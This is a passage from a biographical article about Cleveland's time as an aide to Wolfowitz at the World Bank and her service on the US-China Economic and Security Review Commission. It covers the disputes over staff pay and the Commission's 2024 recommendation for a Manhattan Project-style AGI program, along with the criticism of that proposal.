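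Wolfowitz replaced Poortman that autumn and offered him a less senior post in Central Asia, and Poortman resigned. Wolfowitz said the Middle East department had begun planning the Baghdad office before he arrived, and that the expansion was modest. Several people told Cassidy that the idea had come from Wolfowitz's office. Current and former officials told the Wall Street Journal that Wolfowitz and his staff were the driving force, according to a passage quoted by Global Policy Forum.

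Cleveland was an obvious choice for the trip because few people at the Bank could have known as much about American spending in Iraq. For the same reason, her trip strengthened the suspicion that Wolfowitz was continuing his Pentagon work at the Bank. The press accounts do not include what she reported or recommended, so her influence on the decision is uncertain.

### The dispute over her pay

On January 21, 2006, anonymous staff members sent a complaint to the Bank's investigations hotline and copied it to the executive directors. The World Bank's *Record of Ethics Committee Deliberations on Case No. 2* includes the complaint. The complainants put Cleveland's salary at about $250,000 a year after tax and Kellems's at about $240,000. They alleged that both had received open-ended contracts and a grade that only a handful of the Bank's top officials exceeded.

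In a second email, on February 15, they agreed that Wolfowitz should be able to bring trusted advisers, but argued that political appointees should have fixed-term contracts at a lower grade and that Cleveland's contract should end when Wolfowitz left. The lower grade paid between $129,000 and $226,000 after tax, so Cleveland's alleged salary was about $24,000 above the maximum. Senior management maintained that the advisers' grades and salaries were within Bank policy and reflected their responsibilities.

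The board's Ethics Committee decided that month not to pursue the complaint. It was satisfied with the explanations management and Wolfowitz had given the directors. The decision cleared Wolfowitz's handling of the contracts as an ethical matter, but the committee did not explain why Cleveland's job deserved that grade. It also relied on the Bank's own account, although the complainants had asked for an independent investigation.

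### The inquiry into Shaha Riza's pay

Cleveland had a small part in the controversy that ended Wolfowitz's presidency. Wolfowitz was in a relationship with Shaha Riza, a Bank employee, and the Ethics Committee advised moving her to a job outside his supervision and promoting her to offset the harm to her career. In August 2005, Wolfowitz directed Xavier Coll, the head of human resources, to offer her terms that included a salary of $180,000 after tax and annual raises of about 8 percent.

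Wolfowitz asked Cleveland to find an outside law firm to review the agreement. In a draft note that September, she wrote that she had considered three firms and chosen Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher because it could assemble a strong team within 24 hours. The firm judged the contract reasonable but pointed out that everyone had agreed to the main terms before it began work. Its opinion therefore gave the Bank little protection against overly generous terms.

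Cleveland continued to handle some of the paperwork. In March 2006 Coll sent her a projection of Riza's future salary that she had requested. Later that year Riza moved from the State Department to the Foundation for the Future, and the foundation's chairman wrote to Cleveland for approval. She asked Coll to confirm that the move was consistent with the original agreement, and he did so in December. Wolfowitz had promised to stay out of personnel decisions about Riza, so this work was awkward for someone who worked directly for him. But the World Bank papers do not show that Cleveland set Riza's pay.

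A group of executive directors began investigating in April 2007. The Washington Times (2007) reported in May that the group was also believed to be examining other employment arrangements, including Kellems's. But the questions in the group's draft report concerned staff rules, Wolfowitz's contract, conflicts of interest and the Bank's governance. When Wolfowitz resigned that month, the directors accepted that he and others involved had acted "ethically and in good faith", according to Scoop's *Wolfowitz Resigns as President of the World Bank*. They also concluded that a number of people had made mistakes.

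### Her departure

Kellems announced his resignation on May 7, 2007, when The Washington Times still described Cleveland as a close adviser to Wolfowitz. IPS (2007) quoted Alex Wilks, who wrote for a website that tracked the controversy, as claiming that Wolfowitz had already offered to sacrifice her and that the staff had rejected the offer. Wilks did not say in the article when Wolfowitz had made the offer or to whom.

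Wolfowitz's resignation took effect on June 30. If Cleveland did have an open-ended contract, it would not have ended automatically when he left. The Center for Global Development's *Folsom's Departure Creates Opening to Fix The World Bank Fight Against Corruption* (2008) reports that almost all of his inner circle had gone by January 2008. She had probably left by then, but it is unclear exactly when, or whether she resigned or the Bank asked her to go.

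## The US-China Commission and its 2024 report

In April 2009, less than two years after Wolfowitz left the World Bank, McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, chose Cleveland for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). She took the seat of Mark Esper, a future secretary of defense. According to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Announces the Reappointment of Dennis C. Shea* (2009), she was then the principal of Olivet Consulting. The Commission also credited her with co-leading the work on two of Bush's aid programs, the Millennium Challenge Corporation and the emergency plan for AIDS relief. If so, she did more on AIDS relief than Bolten's role in assembling its team would suggest, although such announcements often rely on information from the appointee.

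### How the Commission works

Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security and to give lawmakers nonbinding advice.

The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and Senate each choose three members for renewable two-year terms. When McConnell picked Cleveland, he had to consult the senior Republicans on the Armed Services and Finance committees. Members are mostly former officials, congressional aides and China specialists. Like Cleveland, several have worked for a party leader.

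The commission publishes a report each year. For the 2024 edition, the members held six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses and received classified and unclassified briefings, according to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). They also visited Taiwan, Japan and three American military commands. Staff analysts do much of the research and drafting. The commissioners negotiate the text, vote on it and choose which recommendations to present as the most important.

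A chair has one vote out of twelve, so she cannot remove a recommendation alone, and she does not necessarily run the hearings. The transcript in USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) shows that two other members, Jacob Helberg and Michael Wessel, presided over the first hearing of 2024. Cleveland arrived late because of traffic and asked her questions when Helberg called on her. The chair signs the letter that sends the report to Congress, helps present it to the public, and probably has more say than other members over staff and scheduling.

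Wessel told the witnesses that most of the Commission's reports were unanimous and that its recommendations usually reflected broad consensus. Unanimity helps the reports appeal to both parties. It also makes individual members' views hard to infer, because each member votes on a package of about thirty recommendations and may care little for some of them.

### Sixteen report cycles

Cleveland served in every cycle from 2009 to 2024, so McConnell must have reappointed her about seven times, most recently in 2022. USCC's *Former Commission Members* lists her as chair in the 2018, 2020 and 2024 cycles and vice chairman in 2019 and 2021. Between 2018 and 2021, she and Carolyn Bartholomew swapped the top two posts each year.

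The chair alternated between Republican and Democratic appointees from 2024 to 2026. Cleveland's last chairmanship was therefore probably due in part to this rotation, and it does not mean that the other members had adopted her views. She began that cycle as acting chairman, when the Commission's roster listed only seven members. "Please emphasize that, the acting part," she told Wessel when he introduced her by that title.

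Her final term ended on December 31, 2024. By then she was also practicing as a psychotherapist. Hal Brands, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, probably took her seat, since the current *Commission Members* page lists him as McConnell's only appointee among the four newcomers in 2025. It is not clear whether she wanted another term.

### Her questions about Chinese technology

The February 2024 hearing illustrates how Cleveland approached technology. The first panel discussed the data that Chinese products collect from Americans. Ivan Tsarynny, who ran the security company Feroot, explained that businesses advertising on TikTok often install tracking code on their websites. The code can keep sending information to TikTok long after the campaign ends.

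Cleveland replied that, in her experience, nearly every company did the same thing, and that what mattered was where the data went. She thought Washington was "behind the curve on TikTok" and wanted to know which Chinese company would be the next problem. She mentioned the shopping platforms Temu and Shein, which the Commission had already studied, and asked whether anyone had assessed the ten largest Chinese companies in this kind of marketing.

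Cleveland was skeptical when the witnesses named the payment service Alipay and a long list of other apps. When the Commission published a paper on Alipay two years earlier, the administration had judged that the risk was largely confined to Chinese citizens studying or traveling in the United States. She asked whether that had changed. She did not think the other companies on the list had TikTok's access to the American market. She seems to have wanted the government to act before an app became popular, but she also wanted evidence that people were using it.

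The second panel covered China's military use of AI and quantum technology. Cleveland first asked whether the United States restricted the transfer of any equipment in the quantum supply chain to China. Edward Parker, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, answered that no broad export controls covered quantum technology, although some existing rules on sensors might apply. Much of the equipment came from Europe and Japan, so Cleveland suggested that any controls would need their cooperation, and Parker agreed. She said that "none of us really understand quantum" and asked him to send the Commission a list of the controls that needed updating.

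### The recommendation on AGI

All twelve commissioners voted for the 2024 report, which the Commission released on November 19. It contained 32 recommendations, and the commissioners had voted to highlight ten of them. By MeriTalk's count, six of the 32 focused on competition in emerging technology.

The first of the ten asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program". Its purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" AGI. To its definition of AGI, as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain, the USCC added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The Commission recommended two specific steps:

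- Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding to go with them, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others".
- Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest level in the government's system for ranking defense orders.

Multiyear contracts would assure companies of government business beyond a single budget year, which could make it easier for them to invest in expensive data centers. Under the DX rating, suppliers would generally have to fill the project's orders before those with a lower rating or none, so the project could get scarce equipment ahead of commercial customers.

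The commissioners did not estimate the program's cost, choose an agency to run it or include any safety requirements. Cleveland's division at OMB would probably have sent back an agency request without a cost estimate.

The other highlighted recommendations were closer to the Commission's usual work on trade and investment. The second would end the de minimis exemption, which lets online purchases worth less than $800 enter the United States duty-free. Others would remove tax benefits for investing in blacklisted Chinese companies, strengthen enforcement of export controls, and require approval for Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies.

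### Cleveland's statement at the release

Cleveland voted for the report and signed the letter that sent it to Congress, but she did not mention AGI in her opening statement. She and the vice chair, Reva Price, had divided the presentation, with Cleveland covering economic findings and Price covering security and foreign affairs.

Most of her statement was about trade. She argued that Xi Jinping's policies held down wages and opportunity in China while relying on other countries to buy what its factories overproduced. She called past American responses to Chinese trade violations "whack-a-mole policy". One of her examples was the large volume of small packages from China. Witnesses had told the Commission that American agencies could not tell whether most of these contained a toy with toxic paint, clothing made with slave labor or a lethal dose of fentanyl. She promoted the "strong recommendation"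 for legislation on this problem, presumably the proposal to end the de minimis exemption.

Cleveland mentioned AI once, in a list with semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnology. She said progress in these fields would "define both economic opportunity and the successful leverage of security power" for any country. She then listed policies that needed constant review, including export controls, limits on imported communications technology, reviews of American investment abroad, and coordination with partners. These would restrict what China could buy, sell or finance, whereas the AGI program would pay American companies to develop technology.

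The division of topics with Price does not fully explain the omission, since Cleveland discussed technology and the AGI program was the Commission's first recommendation. She may have thought the trade proposals had a better chance of passing, or cared more about them. She also planned to take audience questions that day and may have discussed AGI then.

### Who argued for the program

Helberg argued publicly for the program on the day of the release. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters, according to Anna Tong's article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. He argued that countries that were first to exploit rapid technological change could often shift the global balance of power. He also suggested easing permits for data centers, because a shortage of energy infrastructure was holding back the training of large AI models.

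Helberg had taken a similar position at the February hearing, where he called AI "a factory for intelligence". He reasoned that because China has about four times the population of the United States, equal technology and productivity could give it an economy four times as large, so even "parity means the West is losing". A witness that day, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, favored a broader strategy in which the United States would improve its own military AI, slow China's most dangerous uses of it, and work on rules for the technology, in some cases with China. The AGI recommendation concentrated on the first aim.

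The idea came from Michael Kuiken, a Democratic appointee who had spent nearly 23 years working in the Senate. He was not on the roster for the February 2024 hearing, so he probably joined the Commission later in the cycle. He told Axios in February 2025 that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners. He said the government would have to contract with AI companies, as it had worked with industry on the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. The Commission, he said, had largely left the details to the executive branch.

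Both men have had ties to companies with an interest in federal AI policy. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments. Kuiken now sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, an AI developer, but the *Commission Members* page gives no starting date, so he may have joined after 2024. These ties were a good reason to ask for strong evidence, though they do not make the men's arguments wrong.

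### The evidence for a Chinese race

The main objection was that the Commission had not shown that a race existed. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Garrison Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending the American program. None supported Helberg's claim that China was racing to build AGI. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

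The Commission presented evidence of close technological competition between the US and China. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its judgment that the two countries are "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. But a country can try to lead in AI without trying to build a system that matches people at everything.

Lovely pointed to China's national AI plan of 2017, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030. He took the plan's target for the size of the industry as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition, because it was only slightly above a commercial forecast for the Chinese market. A revenue target from 2017 is fairly weak evidence of what Chinese leaders or companies wanted seven years later. Lovely argued only that anyone with solid evidence of a Chinese AGI effort should have put it in the report, not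 that no such effort existed.

Later testimony supports his doubts. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were pursuing every layer of AI development, from chips to applications, but that their goal was not AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He was describing the government's aims, and individual Chinese companies may have others.

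Lovely also found technical mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a model. These suggest careless editing, but the recommendation does not depend on them. His complaint about the definition of AGI matters more, because the definition set two different standards. A system "as good as" people would meet the first half, but the second half required one that surpassed the best human minds at every task. The government could not easily write contracts for AGI, or know when it had succeeded, without choosing between them.

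He worried more that the United States would start an arms race by preparing to win one. He compared the proposal to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warnings helped justify a large military buildup, but new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

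Kuiken answered that the United States should not wait for proof. He had told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time and not to rely on intelligence agencies for a warning. His argument gained some support in early 2025, when models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention. But surprise at a rival's progress is a reason to improve intelligence as well as to start a crash program, and Kuiken's assumption would be hard to disprove.

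When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "definitely risks along the way" but still preferred that the American government have AGI first: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." Randall Schriver, by then the Commission's vice chair, thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic to regulations" and worried more about complacency. In the published excerpt, neither man addressed whether an American program might push China into the race they feared.

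### What became of the proposal

In early 2025 the commissioners were taking the report to lawmakers and administration officials. According to Axios, both Congress and the administration wanted to compete with China and planned to regulate AI only lightly, which made them a promising audience. But Congress was mostly busy with a budget bill, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later.

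The Commission released its next report that November, after Cleveland and Helberg had left. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) again highlighted ten recommendations, one of which was classified. None of the nine public ones called for an AGI program. The classified one concerned "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", so the Commission may have returned to the idea there.

The Commission took a similar approach to quantum computing, calling on Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030 and provide significant funding. This time it stated its main assumption, saying that for this recommendation it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers that could break encryption and is probably hiding its best work. On AI, it proposed letting Chinese customers rent computing power from some advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying the chips,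 so that the US government could monitor its use.

In *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper, Commission staff repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but were more concerned with China's factories. They argued that freely available Chinese models need less computing power to deploy and can help manufacturers collect valuable industrial data. China could therefore gain an advantage in AI even if American controls kept it from training the most powerful models.

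By the 2026 cycle, Schriver was chair and Kuiken was vice chair. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on November 18, has chapters on China's use of data and its efforts to control AI technology from chips to models. Kuiken's promotion does not seem to have made his AGI program the top recommendation again. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes AI proposals including security reviews of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, when Americans use them in critical infrastructure or other sensitive areas. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed.

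Two House committee chairmen addressed Chinese AI models the same week. In their report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses were already using these models widely and that the United States had no open-weight alternative with competitive price and performance. The first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", called for an American competitor to these models.
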